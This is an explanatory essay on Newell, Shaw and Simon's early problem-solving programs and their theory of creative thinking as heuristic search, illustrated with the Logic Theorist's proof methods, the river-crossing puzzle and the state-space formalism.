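# Creative thinking as search: Newell, Shaw and Simon's programs, their conditions for creativity, and the limits of the approach

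## Creative thinking and computers in the 1950s

In the second half of the 1950s three Americans, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, wrote some of the first computer programs that could solve problems people find hard. They based a theory of human thinking on these programs, and their account of creativity grew out of that theory. They held that solving a problem is a search in which the solver generates possibilities and tests them, using rules of thumb to keep the number of possibilities manageable. In their view, creative thinking is also problem solving, applied to problems that are relatively new and difficult, so psychology needs no separate theory of it.

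In *Creativity*, an undergraduate thesis based on long interviews with Simon and five other psychologists, Gross (1964) found that most definitions of the day began with a product that is new and that somebody values. They differed on the process behind the product. Milton Rokeach, a psychologist who studied belief, thought that creative people use a process found in no other kind of thinking, which begins when they ask themselves a significant question. Simon and his colleagues thought that creative thinking was ordinary problem solving under special conditions, of which they listed four.

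### The authors and their programs

The three men met through the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that did much of its work for the US Air Force. Newell arrived there after a physics degree at Stanford and a year of graduate mathematics at Princeton. At Stanford he had studied under George Pólya, a mathematician who wrote about how people discover proofs and solutions, an art he called "heuristic". In his memoir *Allen Newell*, Simon (1997) wrote that he and Newell found common ground quickly, partly because they shared a fascination with heuristic.

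At RAND, Newell helped run a full-scale mock-up of an air-defence station, which let researchers watch how its crew made decisions. The crew needed radar pictures to react to, and no available equipment could simulate them. Newell and Shaw, a programmer who had been an actuary, got a card-programmed calculator to work out the positions of imaginary aircraft and print them as maps. They learned from this that a computing machine could handle symbols for things other than numbers. Simon, who taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh (now Carnegie Mellon University) and studied decision making in organisations, came to the laboratory as a consultant in 1952. He learned the same thing from their maps.

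In the autumn of 1954 Newell heard Oliver Selfridge, of the Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts, describe a running program that learned to recognise letters. He immediately decided to study the mind by simulating it. Early the next year, still employed by RAND, he moved to Pittsburgh to work with Simon, while Shaw stayed in Santa Monica with the computer. They planned to write a chess program, then tried geometry, and finally settled on symbolic logic. According to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), they chose logic partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic.

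The result was the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in that book. Simon worked through its steps by hand on 15 December 1955 to show that the design could work, and the computer produced its first proof on 9 August 1956. The General Problem Solver, intended for problems of many kinds, followed in 1957. Newell and Simon took its central method from a record of one person thinking aloud while working on logic problems. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) presented the Logic Theorist in a leading psychology journal and argued that such programs explain human thought.

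In the spring of 1958 Simon took part in a symposium on creative thinking at the University of Colorado, alongside the psychologists Jerome Bruner, Richard Crutchfield, Mary Henle, Robert MacLeod and David McClelland. He, Newell and Shaw wrote *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1959) for it. The paper circulated as RAND paper P-1320, in a version dated 28 January 1959. It was published in 1962 as a chapter in *Contemporary Approaches to Creative Thinking*, the volume of symposium papers edited by Howard Gruber, Glenn Terrell and Michael Wertheimer.

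### What psychology had to say about creative thought

In the late 1950s, the best-known description of creative thinking was still the one in Graham Wallas's *The Art of Thought* (1926). Wallas divided creative thinking into four stages: preparation, when the thinker works on the problem consciously; incubation, when the thinker has put it aside; illumination, when the answer arrives; and verification, when the thinker checks it. He relied on the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who reported that one of his discoveries came to him as he boarded a bus, with his mind on other things. Many similar stories fit the scheme, but it gives only the order of the stages and doesn't explain how incubation could produce an answer.

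The only proposed mechanisms came from two schools that had disagreed about problem solving since the early years of the century. One school, the associationists, explained thinking by the links that form between a stimulus and a response. Their main example was Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats shut in latched boxes. A cat clawed and pushed until it happened to hit the latch, and over repeated trials it got out sooner. Associationists held that a problem solver also tries one response after another, more or less blindly, and that success strengthens whichever response came just before it. This view suited the behaviourists who dominated American psychology, because they limited science to what an experimenter could observe and measure.

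Gestalt psychologists, whose school began in Germany, thought that this missed what makes behaviour intelligent. Wolfgang Köhler had watched a chimpanzee called Sultan join two sticks and use them to reach a banana, and he did not think Sultan was groping blindly. Max Wertheimer distinguished reproductive thinking, in which a person repeats what worked before, from productive thinking, in which the person grasps how the parts of the problem are related. Wertheimer thought the crucial event was restructuring, in which the solver comes to see the situation differently and sees the solution as part of the new view. The school used the word "insight" for the sudden appearance of the solution.

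Newell and colleagues thought that the dispute between trial and error and insight, as people usually put it, rested on a confusion. Any solver has to examine possibilities in some order. An observer sees trial and error when that order has nothing to do with the problem, but is inclined to speak of insight when the order depends on the problem's structure in a useful way and the solver makes few false starts. A lack of visible errors does not prove much either, because a person can try things out mentally. This account makes insight a matter of degree. The Gestalt psychologists might well have resisted that, because a better order of search is not obviously the same as a new way of seeing the problem.

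Newell and colleagues agreed with the associationists that a mechanism can do the work of thinking, but on little else. They pictured a far more active system than a switchboard of stimuli and responses, one that stores whole strategies and uses them when a problem comes up. Their views were closest to those of Otto Selz, a German psychologist whom most of his successors had neglected, and Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who had used Selz's ideas to study chess players. Selz described a problem as a gap whose shape the solver already knows. The solver must find an X that stands in the relation R to a given element E. The Logic Theorist's task has this form. E is the expression to prove, R is the relation between a proof and the thing proved, and X is the missing sequence of statements.

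### A running program as a psychological theory

Selz had already spoken of operations organised into strategies, and the computer added precision. As Newell and colleagues described it, a program consists of memories that hold symbols, a set of elementary operations on those symbols, and definite rules for combining the operations. Together these determine which problems the program will solve, which it will fail on, and how long it will take on one problem compared with another. Newell and colleagues proposed that psychologists use programs the way physicists use differential equations to deduce what a circuit will do, with the computer working out the consequences. They were not comparing relays with nerve cells, and they said that people could have written such programs even if nobody had ever built a computer.

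Simon never softened this position. Decades later, when psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein sent him a manuscript that called the mind-as-computer idea a metaphor, he objected to the word. In letters they later published in part in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, he insisted that programs simulating thought are theories with the same standing as those of physics.

The most important evidence for the theory was that the program worked. Starting from the axioms of *Principia*, and adding each theorem to its stock as it went, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. Its processes are therefore sufficient for finding proofs of that kind, without any further faculty. This mattered a good deal in the 1950s because many people, as Simon and Newell recalled in *Human Problem Solving*, a survey of the theory as it stood in 1970, had regarded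 problem solving as a mystical, almost magical activity. A program also had to specify every step in order to run, whereas a psychologist writing in prose could cover a gap with a phrase such as "and then she saw the answer".

Sufficiency is still a weaker result than it may sound, because two systems can do the same task in different ways, as a pocket calculator and a schoolchild do when they multiply. Newell and colleagues knew this objection and gave two replies. The first was that nobody had specified a rival mechanism for these tasks, apart from trying every possibility, which would have taken far too long. This was a fair point in 1958, but it could hold only until somebody wrote a different program that did the same job. The second was that their programs behaved like people in some ways. For instance, the Logic Theorist did better when easier theorems came before harder ones, and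 with a well-chosen hint it could succeed where it had failed before, as a student can.

These likenesses were qualitative, and Newell, Shaw and Simon had designed the program to prove theorems, without fitting it to records of people at work. By 1970 Simon and Newell said there was only slender evidence that the program explained the human process, and they acknowledged important differences between its processes and those of human subjects. They still claimed that it had captured one central feature, highly selective search. To test more than that, they needed to know what people do between reading a problem and answering it, and from 1957 they had been asking subjects to think aloud while working.

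Psychologists took up the new kind of theory slowly. Even in Simon's own department, most of the younger staff he tried to recruit in the early 1960s stayed as near to behaviourism as they could. Gigerenzer and Goldstein attributed much of the delay to the computers. At Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where the approach should have been welcome, the computer ran for 83 hours in an average week in 1965–66, and 56 of those hours went on debugging and maintenance. Simon found that explanation convincing, but he was more guarded about their larger claim that the theory came from the tool. He replied that the computer was crucial, but that only people who were already wondering how to describe human beings as processors of information could have thought of using it this way. The history of the RAND laboratory supports his view, since he and Newell were studying how its crews handled information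 before either man had a program to compare with the crews.

### Bellman's protest

Newell and Simon liked to talk about their program as if it were a person. They once named the Logic Theorist as co-author of a paper for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected the paper. Simon used similar language on 14 November 1957, when he addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh with a text he and Newell had prepared together. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), states that the world now contains machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and forecasts what such machines would do within ten years.

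Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND who invented dynamic programming, a method for breaking a long chain of decisions into stages, wrote to the society's journal in protest. Bellman (1958), in *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, opened by mockingly advising would-be prophets never to make negative predictions. His serious complaint was that it was irresponsible to apply "think", "learn" and "create" to machines without carefully stating what the words meant in that context. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Reply*, answered that they had given no special explanation because they used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

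The answer is bold but does not fully address Bellman's complaint. A program that finds proofs has some claim to be called a thinker if the word is judged by what someone can do. But a list of proved theorems does not settle the matter if the word also implies awareness or an understanding of what the symbols stand for, and Bellman was entitled to ask which sense was meant. The Colorado paper came closer to what he wanted for the word "create", because it named conditions for calling problem solving creative and applied them to programs as well as people.

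### Problems, algorithms and heuristics

The theory also needed exact definitions of some ordinary words, which Newell, Shaw and Simon gave in a 1957 conference paper, *Empirical Explorations with the Logic Theory Machine*. They defined a problem as a set of possible solutions together with a test of whether a given one is a solution. Their example was a combination safe, where the possible solutions are all the settings of the dials and the test is to pull the handle. Somebody who wants to open the safe may not know which setting is right, but will recognise it on reaching it.

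In 1957, Newell, Shaw and Simon used "algorithm" to mean a procedure guaranteed to find a solution eventually if there is one. Trying every setting of a safe's lock in order is an algorithm in this sense. If the lock has three dials with a hundred numbers each, there are a million settings, and the right one turns up after about half a million attempts on average. The guarantee may be of little use, because the search can take a very long time. They estimated that their main exhaustive procedure for logic would need hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes.

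A heuristic is a procedure or rule of thumb that may find a solution quickly but does not guarantee one. For example, a burglar might listen for a faint click as each dial of a safe reaches its correct number. If the lock is worn enough to click, each dial takes about fifty attempts on average and the whole safe about 150. If the lock is well made, the burglar hears nothing and the method fails.

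Programmers now call any exact step-by-step procedure an algorithm, which would include the Logic Theorist. In the 1957 sense, an algorithm had to guarantee a solution. The Logic Theorist's methods did not, and it failed to prove 14 of the 52 theorems it was given.

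## Problems as state spaces

The 1957 definition of a problem fits a safe well, because every setting of the dials is a complete attempt that can be tested on its own. In most puzzles, proofs and games, the solver instead starts from a given situation and makes one move at a time, and each move affects which moves are possible next. AI researchers describe such problems with a state space.

A state is a description of the situation at one point in solving the problem, containing everything that bears on what the solver may do next. An operator is a permitted step that turns one state into another. A problem consists of an initial state, a set of operators and a goal test, which determines whether a given state is one the solver wants. The state space is the set of all states that a solver could reach from the initial state by applying the operators repeatedly. A path is a sequence of states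 in which some operator leads from each state to the next. A solution is a path from the initial state to a state that passes the goal test.

### Three missionaries and three cannibals

An old river-crossing puzzle is small enough to work through in full. Three missionaries and three cannibals on the left bank want to get to the right bank. Their boat holds one or two people and cannot cross empty. On either bank, the cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber. Psychologists have often watched people work on this puzzle. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, lists it among the classic tasks in which researchers used step-by-step records to explain people's behaviour as search.

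Three items are enough to describe a state: the number of missionaries on the left bank, the number of cannibals there, and the side the boat is on. Subtraction gives the numbers on the right bank. The initial state is (3, 3, L) and the goal is (0, 0, R). Of the 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 possible triples, 20 obey the rule against missionaries being outnumbered, and 16 of those are reachable from the initial state.

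The operators are the five possible boatloads: one missionary, two missionaries, one cannibal, two cannibals, or one of each. Only three are safe at the start: one cannibal, which gives (3, 2, R); two cannibals, which gives (3, 1, R); and one of each, which gives (2, 2, R). If one missionary crossed alone, two missionaries would be left with three cannibals, and if two missionaries crossed, one would be left with three cannibals.

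The boat now has to come back. From (3, 2, R) the only person who can row it is the cannibal who has just crossed, so the solver is back at the start. From (3, 1, R) one cannibal can return, giving (3, 2, L), or both can, which again restores the start. From (2, 2, R) the missionary can return alone, which also gives (3, 2, L), or the pair can return together and restore the start. If the cannibal returned alone, there would be three cannibals and two missionaries on the left. Two crossings have therefore produced only one state that is both new and useful, (3, 2, L). The shortest solutions take eleven crossings, and this is one of them:

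| Crossing | In the boat | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1, over | two cannibals | (3, 1, R) |
| 2, back | one cannibal | (3, 2, L) |
| 3, over | two cannibals | (3, 0, R) |
| 4, back | one cannibal | (3, 1, L) |
| 5, over | two missionaries | (1, 1, R) |
| 6, back | one missionary, one cannibal | (2, 2, L) |
| 7, over | two missionaries | (0, 2, R) |
| 8, back | one cannibal | (0, 3, L) |
| 9, over | two cannibals | (0, 1, R) |
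| 10, back | one cannibal | (0, 2, L) |
| 11, over | two cannibals | (0, 0, R) |

### The space and the search tree

The rules of the puzzle determine the sixteen states and the moves between them, whether or not anyone tries to solve it. In that sense the state space exists implicitly, and a solver may never see most of it. The solver produces a search tree, which records the paths generated so far and branches wherever the solver has considered more than one move from the same point.

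The search tree can be much larger than the state space, because many paths may end at the same state. After two crossings, the full tree for the river puzzle has five paths, three ending at the initial state and two at (3, 2, L). After eleven crossings it has 11,495 paths, of which four reach the goal, but only sixteen different states appear in them. A solver who keeps a list of the states already visited, and drops any path that returns to one of them, avoids almost all of this work but has to remember the list.

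### Whole plans and single steps

The river puzzle also fits the 1957 definition. A possible solution is a complete plan of eleven boatloads, and the test is to carry out the plan and see whether everybody arrives alive. With five loads to choose from at each crossing, there are 5^11, or 48,828,125, plans, and four of them work.

Generate-and-test means producing candidates one after another and checking each. It is a very wasteful way to cross a river if the solver checks only finished plans. Two of the five possible first boatloads are fatal, so about 19.5 million of the plans fail at the first crossing, and the solver would write out the remaining ten crossings of every one. A solver that moves from state to state tests each crossing as it comes, so rejecting one bad move rejects all the plans that begin with it. This reduces 48.8 million plans to 11,495 paths, even if the solver has no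 clever way of choosing moves.

The two descriptions are compatible, since a path is itself a candidate solution that the solver builds and tests in pieces. Searching step by step helps when the solver can tell that an unfinished attempt is wrong or promising. It would not help with a well-made safe with ten dials, because the solver cannot tell whether any dial is right until all ten are.

### The growth of the tree

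If a solver has *b* choices at each of *d* steps, there are *b*^*d* different paths, so every extra step multiplies the number of paths by *b*. The river puzzle allows a little over two moves per crossing on average, which over eleven crossings produces the 11,495 paths. Simon and Newell put the number of possibilities in chess at roughly 10^120, too many for anyone to examine them all. Critics of AI later emphasized this growth, which they called the combinatorial explosion.

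The same arithmetic makes even a crude heuristic valuable. With ten choices at each of six steps, there are 1,000,000 paths. A rule of thumb that eliminates half of the choices at each step leaves 15,625 paths (5^6), so the solver has one sixty-fourth as many to search.

The rule reduces the search but may eliminate the right move. Suppose that only one path leads to the goal and that the rule keeps the correct choice nine times out of ten, independently at each step. The rule then keeps the whole path with a probability of 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent. The solver does a sixty-fourth of the work and has a roughly even chance of success, which is often well worthwhile.

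Simon also used a larger version of the burglar's safe, with ten dials instead of three. It has 100^10, or 10^20, combinations, and trying one per second would take more than a trillion years on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, opening the safe takes about 500 trials on average, or less than nine minutes at the same pace.

The click lets the burglar recognise partial progress, although the burglar works no faster and the number of combinations stays the same. The burglar can now tell that one dial is correct while the other nine are still wrong, and so can settle the dials one at a time. This replaces one enormous search with ten small ones, whose sizes are added (50 + 50 + …) instead of multiplied. Simon and Newell compared such a progress test to the children's game in which somebody tells you that you are getting warmer, and to climbing a hill by always going upward.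 The time the climb takes depends on the height and steepness of the hill, not on the area of the surrounding country.

### Choosing what to try next

A solver who can't examine every path needs an order in which to try them. Breadth-first search examines all the paths of one step, then all the paths of two steps, and so on. If a solution exists and each step has finitely many choices, this method always finds a shortest one, but it has to hold a whole level of the tree in memory. With ten choices per step, the sixth level has a million paths.

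Depth-first search follows a single path as far as it can, then backs up to the last untried choice when the path fails. It needs little memory because it stores only the current path and the alternatives along it. But it can go a long way down a useless branch, and if it doesn't check for repeated states, it could loop forever in the river puzzle by moving the same cannibal back and forth.

Best-first search estimates how close each waiting state is to the goal and continues from the one that looks closest. In the river puzzle, a simple estimate is the number of people still on the left bank, so (3, 1, R) and (2, 2, R), with four people each, look better than (3, 2, R), with five. Every return trip raises this number, so a person who required improvement at each step would be stuck after the first crossing. Best-first search can continue because it compares each state with the others that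 are waiting. At the sixth crossing, the number on the left bank rises from two to four, and the search continues from there because no better state is waiting.

People seem to search in a different order. De Groot found that chess players follow one line of moves, with little branching, until they reach a position they can judge. They then return to the position on the board and start another line. Simon and Newell pointed out that this is not the most efficient method. MATER, a program Simon wrote with George Baylor to find checkmates, kept a list of promising positions and repeatedly returned to the best of them, and it appeared to search much more efficiently than people do. Simon and Newell suggested that people cannot keep such a list in their heads because they can hold only about seven items in short-term memory and need five or ten seconds to store an item in long-term memory. They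 inferred this from behaviour, but the inference is reasonable because it explains why good players don't use the more efficient method.

### Problem spaces and state spaces

The vocabulary changed as the theory grew. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote about a set of possible solutions, and in 1958 Newell and colleagues contrasted selective search with exhaustive search of "all possibilities". In the same period they compared a problem to a maze in which the solver picks a turning at each junction. By 1970 Simon and Newell had settled on "problem space". "State space", a term engineers already used for control systems, became common in AI at about the same time. Later writers often use it to describe the early programs, usually in place of the original terms.

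The translation can hide a distinction that mattered to psychologists, between the task environment and the problem space. For Simon and Newell, the task environment is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, and the problem space is how a particular person represents it in order to work on it. Each point in a problem space is a state of knowledge, that is, what the solver knows at that moment and can recall in a fraction of a second.

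They illustrated this with a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The solver is told that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits to the other nine letters, and Simon and Newell estimated that trying five a minute would take a month. Many people finish in ten minutes or less. They begin with the right-hand column, where 5 + 5 makes T equal to 0 and carries 1. This new state of knowledge helps with the column where O plus E must give O. E must be 0 or 9, and T is already 0, so E is 9. By always working on the column with the fewest possibilities left, a solver can find six letters without guessing, leaving only 2, 3 and 6 to assign to the last three.

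According to Ohlsson, a problem space in this sense includes the solver's mental picture of the problem, the goal, and the actions the solver will consider, some of which may be purely imaginary. Two people facing the same puzzle can therefore search different spaces. Ohlsson complains that most researchers now use "problem space" to mean little more than "context".

AI researchers still use the formal version. In *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022) define an ordinary planning problem by a goal, a set of states and a set of actions, and use "creative" only for cases where these are insufficient. In their example, a robot has to leave a room with the lights off, and the lights stay off only while something holds down a switch. The robot can move about and push a box onto an empty square. No sequence of those actions reaches the goal,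 so the robot has to discover a new action, pushing the box onto the switch.

On that definition, thinking is creative only when it goes outside the given space. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that creative thinking needed no special process, and they could have replied that looking for a new action is also a search, through a space of possible actions. This reply is consistent, but it does not explain where that second space comes from.

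### The heuristic search hypothesis

So far the state space is only a way of describing problems. The sixteen states of the river puzzle are the same whether the solver searches through them or remembers the answer from a book. In 1976 Newell and Simon made a claim about what solvers do, which they called the heuristic search hypothesis. It concerns physical symbol systems, their name for anything that stores, builds and alters symbols, which in their view included computers and people. They proposed that such a system represents solutions as structures of symbols and solves problems by generating structures and modifying them step by step until one is a solution.

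This claim goes beyond the formalism because it could be false. The reason for it is that real solvers have limited resources. A system that could explore every branch of a growing tree at once would not need heuristics, and Newell and Simon explicitly excluded such systems. People search far more slowly. From what subjects said while thinking aloud, Simon and Newell estimated that a person visits about ten states of knowledge a minute, so a space of a few thousand states is effectively infinite. Even small spaces can be hard to search. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Five discs have only 243 arrangements, yet most people find the puzzle very difficult.

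The hypothesis also implies that heuristics work only if the space contains a pattern, such as the clicks of a worn lock, that the solver can detect and act on. If solutions are scattered through the space at random, one solver can be luckier than another but not more intelligent.

Newell and Simon concluded that a more intelligent solver tends to search less. To solve AX + B = CX + D for X, a competent student subtracts CX from both sides, subtracts B, and divides by A − C. Each expression modifies the one before, and the student never tries a second branch. Newell and Simon still counted this as search, because a student who knew less would have needed a large search. That stretches the word a long way. If a process with no rejected alternatives counts as search, it is hard to say what would not. The real tests of the hypothesis are cases in which solvers branch, fail and back up.

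In 1970, the detailed evidence about people came from chess, logic proofs and letter puzzles like DONALD + GERALD. In the letter puzzle, subjects found the digits in roughly the same order, as expected of someone who works on one thing at a time and cannot remember many tentative guesses. Simon and Newell reported that no subject had behaved as if rapidly searching several parts of a space at once. However, all three tasks have definite symbols and rules, and the theory could explain what people did only after the psychologist had worked out which problem space they were using.

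Some critics argued that the real problem solving is over once a person has found a suitable problem space. Simon and Newell replied that someone who has solved one chess problem or letter puzzle already has the space for the next, yet the next one still isn't trivial. They accepted the weaker objection that finding the space is an important part of the work and that their theory didn't explain it. More than forty years later, Ohlsson still regarded heuristic search as the centre of what psychologists understand about unfamiliar problems, but he called the theory seriously incomplete because nobody had a principled account of where people's problem spaces and search strategies come from.

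## How the Logic Theorist searched for proofs

The Logic Theorist's problems came from the propositional calculus, the part of logic that deals with whole statements. Letters such as p and q stand for statements, and "not", "or" and "implies" build longer expressions from them. Some expressions are true whatever the letters stand for. For example, "if frogs are fish, then frogs are fish" is true even though frogs are not fish. Whitehead and Russell assumed a few of these expressions and derived others from them as theorems, and the program had to find derivations of the same kind. Newell and colleagues compared the difficulty to that of high-school geometry. O'Leary (1991), in *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*, called the program the first published example of automated theorem proving. The logician Martin Davis had written a prover for additive arithmetic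 in 1954, but its results remained unpublished.

The program started with the five axioms of *Principia*:

| Number | Axiom |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | (p or p) implies p |
| 1.3 | q implies (p or q) |
| 1.4 | (p or q) implies (q or p) |
| 1.5 | (p or (q or r)) implies (q or (p or r)) |
| 1.6 | (q implies r) implies ((p or q) implies (p or r)) |

It also had a definition of "p implies q" as "not-p or q", and some rules of inference. Substitution lets a solver put any expression in place of a letter, provided the same expression goes in everywhere that letter occurs. Replacement swaps "implies" for its definition, or the reverse. Detachment derives B from two true expressions, A and "A implies B". Two detachments in a row justify a further rule, chaining, which derives "a implies c" from "a implies b" and "b implies c". A proof is a sequence of expressions, each of which is an axiom, a theorem already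 proved, or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines.

These rules determine which lines are legal but do not help in choosing a useful one, just as the rules of chess do not help a player find a good move.

### Four ways to work backward

Somebody who starts from the axioms and applies the rules will produce theorems forever, with no particular reason to arrive at the one that is wanted. The Logic Theorist started from the expression it had to prove and looked for something that would be enough to prove it. It had four methods for this:

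| Method | Expression to prove | Known theorem | Left to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | B | one that turns into B by substitution and replacement | nothing |
| Detachment | B | A implies B | A |
| Forward chaining | a implies c | a implies b | b implies c |
| Backward chaining | a implies c | b implies c | a implies b |

Despite their names, both chaining methods work backward from the goal. They differ only in which half of the chain the program already has.

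The proof of theorem 2.45, "not-(p or q) implies not-p", illustrates detachment. Theorem 2.16 is "(p implies q) implies (not-q implies not-p)". When "p or q" replaces q, the right-hand side of 2.16 becomes the expression to prove, and the left-hand side becomes "p implies (p or q)". The left-hand side is now theorem 2.2, so detachment completes the proof. The program took about 12 minutes to find it.

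Each method left at most one expression to prove, so the program could succeed by proving any one of the subproblems it had set up. A finished proof was therefore a single path through the search tree. In state-space terms, a state is an expression that still needs a proof, an operator is a method combined with a known theorem, and the goal test is whether substitution can complete the proof.

An executive routine applied substitution first, then detachment, forward chaining and backward chaining. While searching the theorems for substitutions, the program passed over any that suited detachment, so it had to search the list again for those. It added expressions left to prove to a list of subproblems and could apply all four methods to each, which produced more subproblems. It kept a record to avoid working on the same subproblem twice, and it could take up simpler ones first. Newell and colleagues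 pointed out that this network of subproblems grew as the work went on, unlike a decision tree drawn up in advance.

### Finding a theorem that fits

Before trying to fit a stored theorem to a problem in detail, the program ran a quicker check called the similarity test. For each side of an expression, it counted the levels of nesting, the different letters, and the places that letters occupy. Two expressions were similar if these counts agreed. "p implies (p or p)" and "q implies (q implies q)" are similar because each has a single letter, which appears once on the left and twice on the right. Similar expressions are often useful for proving one another. Newell and colleagues found that the program had to attempt substitution in only about ten per cent of its theorems.

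Like any heuristic, the test can reject the right answer. Substituting "p or q" for "p" turns "p implies p" into "(p or q) implies (p or q)", but the two expressions have different counts, so a strict test would never match them.

A matching routine then tried to make the two expressions identical. Suppose the axiom is "p implies (q or p)" and the problem is "r implies (r or r)". The routine used the problem to work out the substitutions. Comparing the first letter of each expression shows that p has to become r, and then q has to become r too. The routine therefore didn't have to search through possible substitutions, whereas a crude solver would generate them in some set order and compare each result with the problem.

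The crude generator, the similarity test and the matching routine all try candidates, but they differ in how much the problem determines which ones they try. Newell and colleagues used them to illustrate how insight could be a matter of degree.

### A dead end and two proofs

Theorem 2.08, "p implies p", looks obvious, but the program had to derive it because it isn't an axiom. The program already had theorem 2.07, "p implies (p or p)".

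Substitution failed because no stored theorem was similar to "p implies p". For detachment, the program needed a theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)", which it could make from axiom 1.3. With different letters, the axiom reads "p implies (q or p)". Putting not-p for q gives "p implies (not-p or p)", which by the definition of "implies" is the same as "p implies (p implies p)". It would then be enough to prove p. But p can be any statement, including a false one, so it has no proof and this branch of the search fails.

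Later in the search, the program tried forward chaining. It already had theorem 2.07, "p implies (p or p)", so it still had to prove "(p or p) implies p". This is axiom 1.2, which the program found immediately by substitution. The finished proof consists of theorem 2.07, axiom 1.2 and the conclusion, and does not include the attempt to prove p.

For theorem 2.01, "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", the program produced a proof of four lines:

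1. (A or A) implies A. This is axiom 1.2.
2. (not-A or not-A) implies not-A. Not-A has gone in for A.
3. (A implies not-A) implies not-A. "Implies" has replaced "or", by the definition.
4. (p implies not-p) implies not-p. The letter p has gone in for A.

The program found the second line by working backward from the last, the theorem it was trying to prove. By the definition, the theorem has the same form as "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p", and comparing that with the axiom shows that A must be not-p. When Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, ran a 1963 version of the program on this theorem, it needed two attempts at substitution. A printed proof generally doesn't show how it was found. It runs from axioms to theorem, though whoever found it may have worked in the other direction and made mistakes.

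### The British Museum algorithm

Newell, Shaw and Simon's 1957 conference paper described a baseline for judging the heuristics, a procedure that generates every possible proof in order of length. They called it the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys at typewriters who would eventually reproduce all the books in the museum. The procedure starts with the axioms, which count as one-step proofs. It makes every permitted substitution, replacement and detachment in these to get the two-step proofs, repeats the process to get the three-step proofs, and continues until it produces the target theorem. It is an algorithm in the sense they used in 1957 because it will eventually reach any theorem that has a proof.

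The procedure begins quite well, generating theorem 2.01 among its first 42 theorems, 2.02 through 2.04 among its first 115, and 2.05 among its first 246. Only one more, 2.07, appears in the first thousand or so. The rest of the chapter's sixty-odd theorems need detachment or more complicated substitutions, and nothing in the procedure makes them appear early.

Newell, Shaw and Simon guessed that the procedure might have to generate a hundred million proofs to cover the chapter. Once it uses detachment, it also has to compare each new expression with all the earlier ones to remove duplicates, so the time grows with the square of the number of expressions. They estimated that the whole chapter would take hundreds of thousands of years. Their 1958 figure, the "hundreds or even thousands of years" mentioned earlier, covers only theorems that the Logic Theorist could prove in a few minutes. Both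 figures are estimates that rest on a guess about how many proofs come first. The general point would hold even if both were a thousand times too high.

The procedure is still a weak baseline, because it uses the target theorem only to check whether the search has produced it. Almost any method that used the theorem to guide the search would do better.

### What the program proved

The experiments ran on RAND's Johnniac computer, which carried out about 15,000 operations a second and had 4,096 words of fast memory. The program received the 52 theorems in the order of the book and proved 38 of them. Newell and colleagues reported that about half of the proofs took less than a minute each, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose steeply, perhaps exponentially, with the number of steps in the proof, as one would expect when searching a branching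 tree.

Most of the 14 failures came when the program ran out of time or space. Theorem 2.31, "(p or (q or r)) implies ((p or q) or r)", only moves the brackets, but the program stopped after 23 minutes without proving it. Another failure was theorem 2.13, "p or not-not-not-p", which Newell, Shaw and Simon knew the program's methods could never prove, however long it ran.

They also changed what the program had in memory. With all the earlier theorems available, it proved theorem 2.12, "p implies not-not-p", in about ten seconds with a single substitution in theorem 2.11, "p or not-p". When they left it only the axioms, it failed. They then gave it the axioms and theorem 2.03, "(p implies not-q) implies (q implies not-p)", and it found a three-step proof in 15 minutes. Theorem 2.03 makes this proof possible because detachment with it leaves only "not-p implies not-p" to prove, which can be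 done in the same way as "p implies p".

Giving the Logic Theorist more theorems did not always speed up its search. It took about 45 minutes to prove theorem 2.48 when it had all the earlier theorems, because they led it into so many dead ends, but about 15 with just the axioms and theorem 2.16. A stored theorem can shorten the path to a proof, but it also adds branches to the search wherever it seems to fit. Newell and colleagues compared this second effect to what psychologists call set, the tendency of people to try an unsuitable approach because of earlier problems. The effect arose because the program had to examine possibilities in some order, not because anyone had designed it in.

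Before its first proof, the program spent about 20 seconds computing the descriptions that the similarity test uses, which cut its later computing time by about a third. One variant also learned in a modest way, by recording which theorems had been useful with each method and trying those first. But the program could not acquire new methods or change the descriptions to make them more useful.

### Running the 1956 program

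The 38 proofs came from a version of the program written for the Johnniac. Newell and Simon published an earlier version in 1956, in a notation that no computer could run at the time, and they tested it by having people act out the program. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* quotes Simon's recollection that in January 1956 he gathered his wife, his three children and some graduate students, and gave each a card, so that each person acted as a component of the program.

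This version seems to have run on a machine for the first time seventy years later. Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, transcribed the 1956 listing and built an interpreter for it. They corrected misprints and supplied operations that Newell and Simon had used but not defined. One routine looped endlessly because it tried to replace a letter with an expression containing that letter. Correctly matching two expressions that both contain replaceable letters takes a more complicated procedure, unification, which computer scientists usually credit to John Alan Robinson's work in 1965. Moews and Shrager prevented the loop by restricting which letters the program could replace, and also rewrote parts of the chaining method.

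In the 1956 program, Newell and Simon specified the search in about 300 instructions. The program could find the steps of a proof and report that a proof existed, but could not print it. Moews and Shrager had to add instructions to print the steps and write a separate program to put them in order.

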